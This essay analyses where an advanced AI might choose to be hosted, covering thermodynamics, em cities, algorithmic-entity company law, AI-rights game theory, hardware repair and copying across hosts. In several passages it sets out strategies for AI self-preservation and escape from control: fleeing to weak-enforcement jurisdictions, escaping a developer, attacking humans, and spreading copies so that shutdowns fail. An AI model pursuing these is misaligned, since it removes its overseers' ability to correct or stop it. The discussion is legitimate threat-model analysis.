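A data centre costs less to cool in a cold climate, which is one attraction of Scandinavia. Physics gives another reason to prefer the cold, and some people have used it to predict that advanced machines would eventually move to colder places.

The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow that uncertainty simply to vanish, so it has to leave the computer, normally as heat. The least energy that will do this is

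E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012, as *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) reports.

At room temperature (300 K), erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, close to the temperature of space far from any star, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the same energy can erase 100 times as many bits.

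A computer would have to be somewhere already cold to get that gain. Cooling it in a freezer on Earth would not help, because even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move 1 joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K, so the total energy per bit would be the same as at room temperature.

Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, used this to explain why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. They supposed that advanced civilisations, which may well consist of machines, would want to process information as efficiently as possible and would move to the cold outer parts of the galaxy. Starlight warms any solid object, and it weakens with distance from the galactic centre. Far enough out, the heat an object receives falls with the square of the distance R, while the heat it gives off rises with the fourth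 power of its temperature. The two balance when

T ∝ 1/√R

so the computation available per joule grows as √R. A machine four times as far out could do twice as much with the same energy. The benefit stops where the matter to build with runs out. The middle of a giant gas cloud can be as cold as 10 K, but such clouds last only about a million years, which Ćirković and Bradbury think too short for most of these civilisations.

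They call the assumption about efficiency the most controversial of their eight. They defend it with a version of instrumental convergence, arguing that a civilisation devoted to pleasure and one devoted to achievement would both want as much computation as they could get.

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed waiting instead of moving. The universe is cooling as it expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years its background temperature will level off near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule used then would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now. By their estimate, converting the Earth's mass into energy then would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. A civilisation made of software could pause itself and not experience the wait. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals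 sleep through a hot summer.

A computer can avoid much of the energy use that Landauer's principle requires for erasing bits through reversible computing, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards and so erases nothing. Sandberg and colleagues accept this but reply that any real machine makes errors, and correcting an error means erasing a bit. Even a very well-built machine will therefore still need to do some erasure using little energy.

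Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the case for waiting until the universe is colder to compute. The calculation assumes that a computer has to dump its disorder into the background radiation of space. But the computer could use anything that isn't yet in equilibrium, and the present universe is full of such things. Each bit of order used up erases one bit of error, and this rate is the same now as it will be in a trillion years. For example, if one block is at 400 K and an identical block is at 100 K, an engine running on the heat that flows between them can erase bits until both reach 250 K. The number of bits it can erase depends on the blocks and their temperatures, not on the temperature of the sky.

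Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference within it. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation more reason to take control of matter early, including matter that is otherwise useless to it. This seems right as an objection to waiting, but there is still a case for moving, because a machine that simply releases its heat into its surroundings, as every data centre does, can in principle erase more bits per joule in a colder place.

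Present chips are far too inefficient for this to matter. According to the figures Ho and colleagues collect, switching a single logic gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum at room temperature. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 200 million times the minimum. Wires probably account for most of a chip's energy use, and the energy needed to charge one is ½CV², where C is its capacitance and V the voltage, so it doesn't depend directly on temperature.

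One estimate is that chips of the current type could eventually become about 200 times more energy-efficient, though the uncertainty is wide. At the historical pace of improvement, that would take about 21 years. Even then, a simple 4-bit calculation would use about 74,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

Suppose an AI moves from Singapore at 303 K to northern Norway at 273 K. Landauer's minimum falls by 10 percent, but it is at most one part in 35,000 of the energy the gates use, so the move saves at most about 3 parts in a million of that energy. The saving on cooling could be far larger. If the Singapore site draws 1.4 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers and the Norwegian site draws 1.1 (invented but plausible figures), the move cuts electricity use by 21 percent.

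Even a cold climate may not be decisive. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* finds that most of Europe's AI compute is now in the Nordic countries, but projects that France will have the largest share by 2031, at 37 percent. AI data centers are also sited in Tennessee and Abu Dhabi, neither of which is cold.

### The case for crowded places

Hanson, an economist and one of the critics of waiting, expects brain emulations, or "ems", to crowd together in cities. Ems are computer models that copy the structure of a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. He explains why in his book *The Age of Em* and more briefly in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), published in Angle Journal.

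Hanson writes that doubling a city's population today tends to raise output per person by 10 percent. The larger city also has 21 percent more patents and 11 percent less road to maintain per person. But it has 12 percent more crime and 34 percent higher traffic congestion costs, and congestion now limits how far cities grow. Ems would face little congestion, because they could meet virtually and travel by data cable when they had to move. Since they would still benefit from larger cities, Hanson expects most ems to live in a handful of enormous cities, or even just one.

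The speed of ems strengthens the argument. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. To an em at that speed, the 83-millisecond round trip between Frankfurt and Oregon would feel like 83 seconds, which is too long for a conversation. The round trip across a city 20 kilometres wide would feel like a fifth of a second.

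In the chapter *Infrastructure*, Hanson reasons that high rents near the centre of such a city would make buildings taller and deeper, and would favour computers that fit more processing into each cubic metre even if they cost more. The hardware would produce a great deal of heat. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects em cities to be very hot and speculates that the first might appear in Norway.

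So Hanson's ems might also start somewhere cool, but for a different reason, and unlike the physicists' machines, they would use more energy to save time. A computer wastes less energy per step when it runs slowly. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilisation so large that a message takes 326 million years to cross it, and don't consider the delay much of a problem. Hanson's ems, however, have to earn wages and compete with others nearby. An AI under that kind of pressure would pay more for fast chips close to the others it works with, while one with no deadline and a fixed supply of energy would benefit more from a cold location.

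Hanson's figures describe people in human cities, so they are weak evidence about emulated minds and weaker evidence about AI systems that are not copies of people. The gains he describes come from many separate workers who trade, compete and learn from one another. If a developer runs ten thousand copies of one model in a single building, those copies can already get most of these gains within a few hundred metres. They might gain little from being next to another company's data centre, unless the work they needed was being done there.

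## What could a country's law offer an AI?

A country's law affects what people can do to an AI and what the AI can make them do, even though identical servers would run it at the same speed in Oslo and in a country with no working courts. The law might attract an AI by leaving it alone or by protecting it, but countries that do one well usually do the other badly.

A country with weak enforcement could offer an AI freedom from interference, since nobody is likely to inspect a data centre, return a runaway copy to its developer or order an operator to switch a system off. But the AI would also have little legal protection against an operator who doubled its rent or a gang that wanted its chips. A country with reliable legal protection lets anyone with legal standing own property, enforce contracts and sue for damage.

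An AI that proves theorems on machines it already controls might care mostly about being left alone. One that has to keep buying electricity and replacement chips would care more about legal protection, if the courts would hear its case.

### Where a company registers

Companies can go to court, so most of the legal writing on this subject is about whether software could run one. Where a company is registered has little to do with where its machines are. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) sets out three rules that hold almost everywhere: a company can incorporate in any jurisdiction, regardless of where it operates; it can do business in virtually any other; and wherever it does business, it remains subject to the company law of the jurisdiction where it incorporated.

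Suppose a company registers in the Marshall Islands and rents accelerators in Virginia. Marshallese law determines who may run the company and what it must disclose about its owners, but American police can still reach the chips, and an American judge can order the cloud provider to disconnect the company. Registering involves paying a fee and filing some paperwork, without moving any hardware. If an AI favoured Marshallese company law, we could not infer from that where it wanted to run.

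### Software in charge of a company

LoPucki uses "algorithmic entity" to mean a company or similar legal body in which software makes the decisions without human participation. A human may have written the software, as long as that person can no longer change it. He argues that governments could not control such entities.

Software can lawfully have sole control of an American limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose members write most of its rules themselves. The same is true of most other kinds of company in most countries. Companies can also switch from one jurisdiction's rules to another's quickly and easily. Governments, especially in the United States, mostly cannot tell who controls the companies they register, so they cannot tell which ones have no human in charge. Governments also compete for registration fees, so if one banned control by software, the companies affected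 would register with another.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, charter competition, and LoPucki has some evidence for the incentive behind it. Hundreds of national and local governments sell registrations, and in 2005 registrations brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A small state that depends on this income has good reason to give companies what they want. Since companies would rather have no regulation, he expects the competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all".

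His evidence on secrecy needs an update. When he wrote, most American states registered companies without asking who owned them, and shell companies had bought three quarters of the Los Angeles homes sold for more than $5 million over three years. A bill requiring companies to identify the people who controlled them had been before Congress for nine years, and he thought it unlikely to pass. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so his description largely holds again for those companies.

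LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, because police can't imprison a program and the threat of death doesn't deter one. But the founder sets the software's objectives before giving up control, and those could be anything from terrorism to philanthropy. Some donors might trust a program to follow their instructions more faithfully than a charity would. In all these cases a person chooses the purpose and probably the place of registration. LoPucki shows what the law would allow software to do, and the argument would hold even if no AI preferred one jurisdiction to another.

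### Bayern's company without members

The method behind LoPucki's first step comes from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes it as follows:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the contract that contains its internal rules, under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software determines.
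3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines that run the software and any intellectual property rights in it.
4. The founder leaves.

The company that remains has no members and is bound by its own rules to carry out the software's decisions. The software can use the company to make contracts, own property and sue. It need not be intelligent. Bayern's examples include a broker of cloud computing, which could be fairly simple. But the software would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a court can rule against a company that doesn't answer a lawsuit.

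Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, objects to the fourth step, arguing that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. Bayern replies with a variant in which the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both. Each company then has a member, but no human is in charge. LoPucki doubts that the version without members works but accepts this one.

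Bayern adds that the method needs to work in only one state, because other states generally defer to a company's home state on its internal governance. Scherer would therefore have to be right about every state to rule the method out. If so, a single permissive jurisdiction could supply algorithmic entities to the rest of the world without a data centre of its own.

### Has a race begun?

Several jurisdictions have made what look like early moves in such a race by passing laws on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). People create a DAO online by writing its rules into software on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Holders of its tokens usually vote on what it does, so humans control a typical DAO and it is not an algorithmic entity. In October 2023 there were more than 19,000 DAOs, and together they held over $17 billion.

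Vermont, Wyoming and Tennessee created special forms of LLC for DAOs, and a Utah law that took effect in 2024 created a separate type of entity for them. Malta, the Marshall Islands and the Cayman Islands offer similar legal forms. Blaszczyk's 2024 reply to LoPucki, *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*, argues that these laws do not amount to a meaningful race. The ordinary LLC already allows nearly everything a founder could want, and the special forms in Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont are stricter than the ordinary LLC. Blaszczyk expects them to take little business from Delaware.

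He also points out that some founders don't register at all because they believe no state could enforce its law against them. This became riskier in 2023, when a federal court in California entered a default judgment against one unregistered organisation, Ooki DAO. According to the American regulator that brought the case, Ooki DAO's founders had believed that its structure would protect them from oversight.

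Blaszczyk argues convincingly that states are not racing to the bottom, but his reason, that they are already there, offers little comfort to anyone who worries about algorithmic entities. If he is right, LoPucki's outcome needs no further competition between states. But if an ordinary LLC serves equally well in many places, an AI has no strong reason to favour Wyoming over Delaware.

None of these laws makes an AI a legal person. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that AI systems do not currently have legal rights and duties of their own. Some legislatures want to keep it that way. In 2024 Utah, despite its new DAO law, barred its government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. For now an AI could use the courts only through a company or a human. Arbel and colleagues have proposed the "A-corp", a type of company designed for AI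 agents, which would make that arrangement official.

### Why an AI might want rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that governments should go further and let capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damage in their own right. The proposal is meant to protect humans, and the argument for it does not depend on whether AI is conscious. It applies to systems that have goals partly in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are powerful enough to have some chance of winning a fight with humanity but not to be sure of it.

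The law currently treats an AI as its developer's property. A developer that discovers unwanted goals in a system has every reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would take the developer's side. The AI can foresee this. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks, meaning that it tries to disable the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

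| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring one another. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The exact amounts don't matter as long as their order stays the same.

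The order depends on debatable assumptions, including that an attacker does better than a defender and that neither side is overwhelmingly stronger. An AI that was certain to win with few losses would have no reason to want peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Punishment can't solve the problem in this model, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing left to lose. A ban on deleting AI systems might work better. If it raised the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 when humans exploit it and it obeys, and left humans with 3,500, the AI would obey, since attacking would get it only 1,000. This peace is fragile, because it requires the two sides to have more than 4,000 to share. The AI needs more than 1,000 to go on obeying, and humans need more than 3,000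 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. If the prize for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such ban could work.

Contracts increase the total value the parties share rather than just dividing it differently. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6, the seller values them at 1, and they agree on a price of 3. If they trade, each ends up with a payoff of 3, because the buyer has goods worth 6 minus the price and the seller has the money instead of goods worth 1. Without a court, a seller who takes the money and keeps the goods does better than an honest one, and the buyer is similarly tempted to cheat, so they never trade. If a court will make cheats pay compensation, a cheat ends up with 2 and an honest party with 3.

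An AI and a developer could use contracts to make ordinary bargains, such as some computing time in exchange for a cure for one kind of cancer. Each bargain leaves both sides a little better off and gives them a reason to still be there for the next one. Salib and Goldstein argue that over a long enough period the value of this trade exceeds anything either side could seize by force. The two sides could not use a contract to promise not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

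### If only some countries granted them

Salib and Goldstein remark that traders are better off "opting into a jurisdiction where contract rights are vigorously enforced". They mean traders in general, so applying this to AI systems is a further inference. But if their model is right and countries differ in the rights they give AI systems, it follows fairly directly that AI systems would favour countries that gave them rights.

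If one country lets AI systems own property and make contracts while its neighbour treats them as property, an AI in the neighbouring country can try to leave, as well as attack or ignore. Suppose that leaving successfully is worth 3,000, the same as the peaceful outcome, that a failed attempt is worth nothing, and that staying leads to mutual attack, worth 1,000. Leaving is then the better choice if its chance of success is more than one in three. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are arbitrary, but the AI would have a reason unrelated to chips or electricity to prefer one country over the other.

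Salib and Goldstein mention that an AI might try to escape to its owner's competitor in return for resources or a little freedom. A country that offered freedom would be a bigger temptation, and developers in a neighbouring country would see this. They might respond by guarding their systems more closely and shutting them down at the first sign of unwanted goals. So rights in one country could make relations between humans and AI worse in a neighbouring country.

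It is also doubtful that the first country would let escaped AIs stay. A country with reliable property rights protects developers' property too, and under its neighbour's law the escaped weights are stolen. If its courts ignored the developer's claim, foreign investors would worry that the courts might ignore theirs. An AI could probably rely on being allowed to stay only if its developer had released it or the country's law expressly covered escaped systems.

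An AI that can keep its earnings is worth less to its owner, so developers would have reason to avoid a country that allowed this. Unless the country offered them something in return, most training would happen elsewhere, and the AI systems with the most to gain from its law would start out in other countries.

### Good courts are no use without standing

At present an AI has little reason to choose a country for its courts, because it can't sue anyone. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Filan, Salib imagines a future OpenAI model with a cryptocurrency wallet. If Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took all the coins, the model would have no legal complaint, because the coins would be his by default. People could also freely break their promises to the model.

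An AI that wanted to escape its owner would be worse off in a country with better courts, because they would more reliably enforce the owner's rights and any order to hand the system over. As long as AI has no legal standing, such a system therefore has reason to favour countries with weak enforcement. Granting AI systems rights could reverse this, and a country that wanted them to stay within reach of its courts would have to give them something to gain there.

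A company would give an AI some of the benefits of standing without any change in the law. In Bayern's third step, the company comes to own the AI software that controls it. The AI is still property, but no human owns it. The founder can transfer only what the founder owns, so this route suits an AI whose owner has chosen to give it up. If a runaway copy set up a company through a human helper, the developer could still sue that company for the return of the copy's weights.

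Reputation might partly replace courts. Filan suggests that it already serves much of the same purpose. His phone was recently stolen in Britain, and pursuing the matter there would have cost more than the phone. Companies mostly treat him well anyway, partly because he can complain about them in public. Salib agrees that reputation matters, but thinks it works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. He thinks a complex economy also needs law. An AI might manage in a country with poor courts if it had a few regular suppliers, but probably not if it bought from thousands of strangers.

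### The chips are where the police are

A company can already register in one jurisdiction, operate in another, and sign contracts under the law of a third, often English or New York law. An AI acting through a company could do the same, combining lax company law with strict contract enforcement.

The police who protect a data centre from thieves can also order its operator to switch off the servers, so an AI running there can't have the protection without the risk of being shut down. Most of the best hardware is in the United States, where the authorities are well able to do both, and much of the rest is in China. A large model that preferred weak enforcement would have to give up most of the places where it can run well, but a small one could run almost anywhere, including in countries where nobody would look for it.

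An anonymous company could still rent chips in the United States. Its anonymity would slow investigators trying to find out who was behind it, but would not stop the cloud provider from cutting off the service. LoPucki's entities would therefore be safest doing work that needs little hardware or that they can quickly restart elsewhere.

### How long a promise lasts

A government that grants rights can withdraw them, and Salib and Goldstein allow for this in their model. Trade can be worthwhile even if this risk isn't small. Suppose an AI gains 500 a year from trade, and at the end of each year there is a fixed chance that the country permanently withdraws its rights, after which it gains nothing. If that chance is 5 percent, the rights last 20 years on average and the AI can expect 10,000 in total, twice the 5,000 in the table for attacking humans who don't fight back. At 10 percent, trading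 and attacking are worth the same, and at 20 percent trade is worth only 2,500.

A known end date for the rights would be worse than a constant risk of their ending. If everyone knew that the rights would end in 2040, neither side would have any future trade to lose in the final year, so both would attack. Expecting that, each would do better to attack in 2039, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the present. Salib and Goldstein describe a similar collapse for bans on deleting AI systems, which they think the systems would have particular reason to distrust. Humans give up something every year under such a ban, and they would be more tempted to repeal it the more valuable the work they could make the AI do. Contracts are more credible because both sides lose if the trade stops.

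Another difficulty is that humans who expect AI systems to become more powerful than them within ten years have a reason to attack while humans are still stronger. Salib and Goldstein call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the rise of Athens. They expect the gains from trade to weaken this reason to attack too.

An AI choosing between countries would want to know how likely each one was to keep its legal commitments, as well as what its law currently allowed. A long record of honouring unpopular property rights would be good evidence of reliability. So would dependence on fees from AI-run companies, because a small state that lived on those fees would lose its income if it drove the companies away, just as Delaware would suffer if it drove away its corporations. But a state that small would probably have few chips, and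 it could do little for an AI whose hardware was in a larger country that had reversed its policy.

### An AI that obeys the law

Developers might avoid some of these problems by training AI to follow the law even where the law doesn't formally apply to it. Kolt and colleagues survey research on this idea, which they call legal alignment. In one version, an AI would follow the rules that would bind a human in its position. For example, it would refuse to make fraudulent claims when selling a product. They present it as a minimum standard that other safety methods would add to.

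Such an AI has to know which country's law to follow. The options Kolt and colleagues list are the law of the place where the AI operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people affected by its actions live. They leave open which law should apply and who should decide. In a particular case, the AI could look at location data, information about its user and any contract that names a jurisdiction.

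The choice of which country's law an agent is trained to follow could create a host preference or prevent one, though this is again an inference. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect photographs from the web and sort them by face, which is illegal where the agent's servers are but legal in the next country. If the agent is trained to follow the law of the server's location, it can make the job legal by moving it across the border. An agent that cared about both the task and the law would have a reason to do so, and the more firmly it refused to break the law, the more useful the move would be. If it had to follow the law of the people in the photographs instead, moving the servers would not change whether the job was legal.

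An operator could also evade a ban that depends on the server's location by telling the AI that the server is in a different country, and the AI might not be able to detect the lie. The location of the people affected may be just as hard for the AI to check, but the operator would often have less control over the evidence.

A cautious developer could tell an AI to obey every law that might apply. This would work until two laws conflicted, such as when one country required the operator to keep records of a conversation and another required it to delete them. The AI would then have to refuse the job or break one of the laws. If moving to a different host would put the AI outside one of the jurisdictions, it would have a reason to move even if it had no wish to escape any country's law.

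## Would an AI need the people who live there?

An AI would depend on people to keep its machines working, whichever country's law it ran under. A data centre needs technicians to replace broken parts, engineers to maintain the power and cooling, and a supply of new chips. These are easier to find in some places than in others, which might give an AI a reason to prefer Virginia to a remote island. The strength of that reason depends on how often the machines break and how much skill it takes to fix them.

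### How often hardware fails

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a language model with about 16,000 accelerators. In 54 days the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of these stops. A single failure can halt the whole run because the accelerators wait for one another.

With eight accelerators in each server, that is roughly 3.8 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate of 2.3 for a newer Meta run on about 32,000 accelerators. At that rate, the average server would interrupt a run about once every 14 months.

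But failure rates vary a lot. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 accelerators would have a failure every 18 minutes, whereas the rate of 2.3 would mean one every 50 minutes. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that the rate on one of Meta's research clusters ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. Jobs that used eight accelerators on those clusters averaged 47.7 days between failures, while jobs that used 1,024 averaged 7.9 hours. A single copy of a very large model, which fits on one modern server, might therefore run for weeks without a failure.

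Many failures can be fixed without anyone visiting the machine. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 servers. Ten came with an Nvidia error code, and Nvidia's listed remedy for each was to restart or reset something. Meta's Llama 3 training run needed significant manual intervention only three times.

But automation often keeps a job running by moving it to a healthy server, and someone still has to fix the broken one. On Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, software makes some repairs itself but issues maintenance tickets when a component needs replacing, according to *Aurora* (2025).

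### A cluster that nobody repairs

IBM's experience gives a rough idea of what would happen if those tickets went unanswered. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2 percent of IBM's servers crashed from hardware faults in an average month, and 5 percent in the worst case. If no crashed server ever came back, the share still working after m months would be (1 − f)^m, where f is the share that crashes each month.

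| Servers lost each month | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 78 percent | 48 percent | 30 percent |
| 5 percent | 54 percent | 16 percent | 5 percent |

Server failures would disrupt a large training run long before half the cluster had failed. IBM keeps about a tenth of its servers as spares so that a job can always restart at full size. Without repairs, the spares would run out in about five months at the average failure rate and in two months at the worst rate.

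An AI that needed only one server could last much longer. By the same calculation, a building that started with 1,000 servers would have one still working after 28 years at the lower rate, or after 11 years at the higher rate.

These estimates are too pessimistic about servers that would have worked again after a restart, but far too optimistic about the building. They ignore ageing and assume that servers fail one at a time, when a broken cooling pump or transformer could stop hundreds at once. The electricity would also stop if nobody ran the grid. Spare servers could make up for missing computer technicians for months or years, but they would be no help without power. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have more reason to care about a country's electricians than about its computer technicians.

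### How many people it takes

Even a big data centre needs few people to repair its servers. At IBM's average failure rate, a site with 10,000 servers would have 200 fail each month. If each repair took two people a full day (an invented figure), the site would need about 20 full-time technicians. It would also need staff for power, cooling and security, but an owner could hire that many people in most countries or fly them in, as oil companies do for offshore platforms.

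If an AI rented its hardware, the operator would hire the technicians and include their cost in the rent, so local skills would matter to the AI only through the price and reliability of the service. An AI would have to think about technicians directly if it owned its machines, or if it had taken them from the people who used to maintain them. Even an AI that owned its machines might be unable to get them repaired. IBM says that the vendor has to fix or replace most systems whose accelerator boards or internal links fail, and a vendor might refuse to serve a customer with no legal owner.

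### If the AI supplies the expertise

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that where work happens will depend less on skilled people. It asks whether AI will make thinking as easy to relocate as the shipping container made manufacturing. Companies can already change their legal home fairly easily, but their managers and staff tie operations to particular places. As AI agents do more of the work, more of a company's labour can move between data centres.

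The article's main example is science. If AI systems can form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results as well as the best scientists can, a laboratory no longer has to be near those scientists. It still needs people to carry out the experiments, but they need less training. Companies would then give more weight to available compute, friendly regulation and cheap electricity. The author worries that Europe will find it harder to compete on all three.

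This argument is about companies, and the article gives no data for it. But the same reasoning applies to an AI's choice of country, because an AI that does the expert thinking itself gains little from having experts nearby.

The article takes its example of the less trained worker from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagined a worker who has no background in a job and wears a smartphone on a headset. An AI sees and hears what the worker does and gives instructions for each movement. Workers would then be "more valuable for their hands than their heads". He noted that average income worldwide was around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earned more than $100,000, and thought AI guidance could close much of the productivity gap.

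If he is right, an AI looking for workers would favour places with many people willing to do manual work for modest pay. That is nearly the opposite of the claim that it would seek out skilled people. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI could speed up physical production, predicts that AI will direct human workers before factories are fully automated, because directing people requires only better thinking from the AI. It adds that the pace will depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

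### What Google's technicians do now

Data centres already work a little like this. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that diagnoses faulty machines at Google, each with more than 100 replaceable parts. After hours of automated tests, the system identifies the part that is probably at fault and tells a technician what to do. If that part is a processor, the technician first takes it out and puts it back. If the machine fails its tests again, the technician replaces the processor and then, if necessary, the motherboard.

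In the early days, Google's engineers and technicians decided which repairs to try. Automated diagnosis now covers 94 percent of cases on machines with Nvidia's H100 chips, up from 83 percent under the older system of hand-written rules. In a live comparison, the new system cut the average repair time on those machines by 18 percent, but the comparison included only 225 repairs, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. Machines now spend longer waiting for a technician than being tested, so the shortage of technicians delays repairs more than diagnosis does.

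These technicians, however, are trained, unlike Shulman's workers. When repeated repairs fail, expert technicians diagnose the problem manually. Wen and colleagues also warn that an unusual instruction could damage the hardware, for example by having someone swap a high-voltage component that is still powered. A trained technician would probably refuse, but someone who had never opened a server might follow such an instruction from the headset. Until AI guidance is very reliable, an AI would have good reason to want people who can spot its mistakes.

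### Equipment and know-how that stay put

Inference Magazine concedes that some things will be harder to move. Existing institutions will at first hold most of the practical know-how, universities have specialised equipment, and building a new laboratory elsewhere is inconvenient. The author therefore doesn't predict precisely where science will happen.

These are good reasons to keep an experiment where it is, but weaker reasons to run the AI nearby. If computing were cheapest in Oregon, a model there could guide a technician in a Frankfurt laboratory, since the signal delay would hardly matter for step-by-step instructions.

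Practical know-how also belongs to operators more than to countries. HardwareDx learned from Google's confidential records of past repairs and from faults that experts had labelled, which takes many months for each type of machine. An AI that moved to an operator without such records would have to learn much of this again, even if plenty of technicians lived nearby.

Some of the know-how carries over to new machines. When Nvidia's H200 became generally available, a version of HardwareDx that had first learned from the older H100 handled 72 percent of repair cases correctly, compared with 60 percent for the hand-written rules. Four months later it reached 94 percent. An experienced operator therefore has an advantage, but it may not last long.

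Chip-making is much harder to reproduce. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman pointed out that ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, relies on suppliers of parts that nobody else makes. An AI that needs new chips depends on the people at these companies wherever it runs. But chips are easy to ship, so this gives the AI a reason to prefer a country that can import them, not to move to the Netherlands.

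### Who would still matter

An AI would most need local people to maintain the power and cooling, because that work is urgent and varies from one building to the next. After them, it would most need technicians who can work safely and notice a bad instruction. It would need local scientists and software engineers less, since an AI capable enough to choose its own host could probably do much of their work.

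Skilled staff also have some power over an AI that depends on them. Twenty irreplaceable specialists could refuse to work or switch the machines off, so the AI would have to take their wishes seriously. An AI that cared about control might therefore prefer a place where many people could do each job, even if they did it less well.

### Robots and remote staff

A robot wouldn't have to be very versatile to take over routine server repairs. It would need to find the right machine, change a part and reconnect the cables, and the owner could design the building to make this easy. A few dozen robots might be enough for the 10,000-server site. Shulman expects human manual labour to keep its value until there are nearly as many robots as people, but he is describing the whole economy, and for one data centre the robots' abilities matter more than how many exist worldwide.

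Burst pipes and burnt-out transformers are harder for robots to fix because each emergency is a little different. An AI would stop needing local people only when robots could deal with such problems and repair one another. Even then, it could still depend on factories run by people elsewhere for chips and spare parts.

Complete independence would take much more. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone in which a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, and finds it plausible within 5 to 10 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra explains that these systems would also run the mines and chip factories, so they could carry on if a plague killed everyone. A country's workforce would then no longer matter to them, though its minerals and power stations still might.

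Remote staff could already do much of the skilled work. On Lablup's cluster, five organisations used shared monitoring data to trace a storage problem that appeared only when about 60 servers ran together. Anyone with access to the data could do that kind of diagnosis remotely. But a remote engineer mostly supplies thinking, which a capable AI could do itself, and can't replace a part without a person or machine on site. Remote staff would become more useful once a site had robots they could control. The robots would need to be dexterous, but the staff could supply the judgement, so an AI might stop needing local residents before robots could work on their own.

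## Would an AI that can be copied need to choose one place?

An AI that could copy itself might not need to choose one country, because software can run in many places at once. It might put one copy in Norway, another in Kenya and a third in Japan. But it couldn't run everywhere, because hosting costs money and hosts can turn it away, so it would still have to decide which hosts to use and how many.

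### Three poor hosts or one good one

Suppose an AI wants at least one copy of itself to be running a year from now. A good host has a 10 percent chance of shutting it down by then, and a poor host has a 40 percent chance. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) If three poor hosts act independently, the chance that all of them shut it down is 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40, or 6.4 percent. The AI's chances of survival are therefore:

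One good host: 1 − 0.10 = 90 percent

Three poor hosts: 1 − 0.064 = 93.6 percent

Spreading out is better, even though each poor host is four times as likely to shut the AI down. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that a single event closes all three:

0.90 × 0.936 = 84.2 percent

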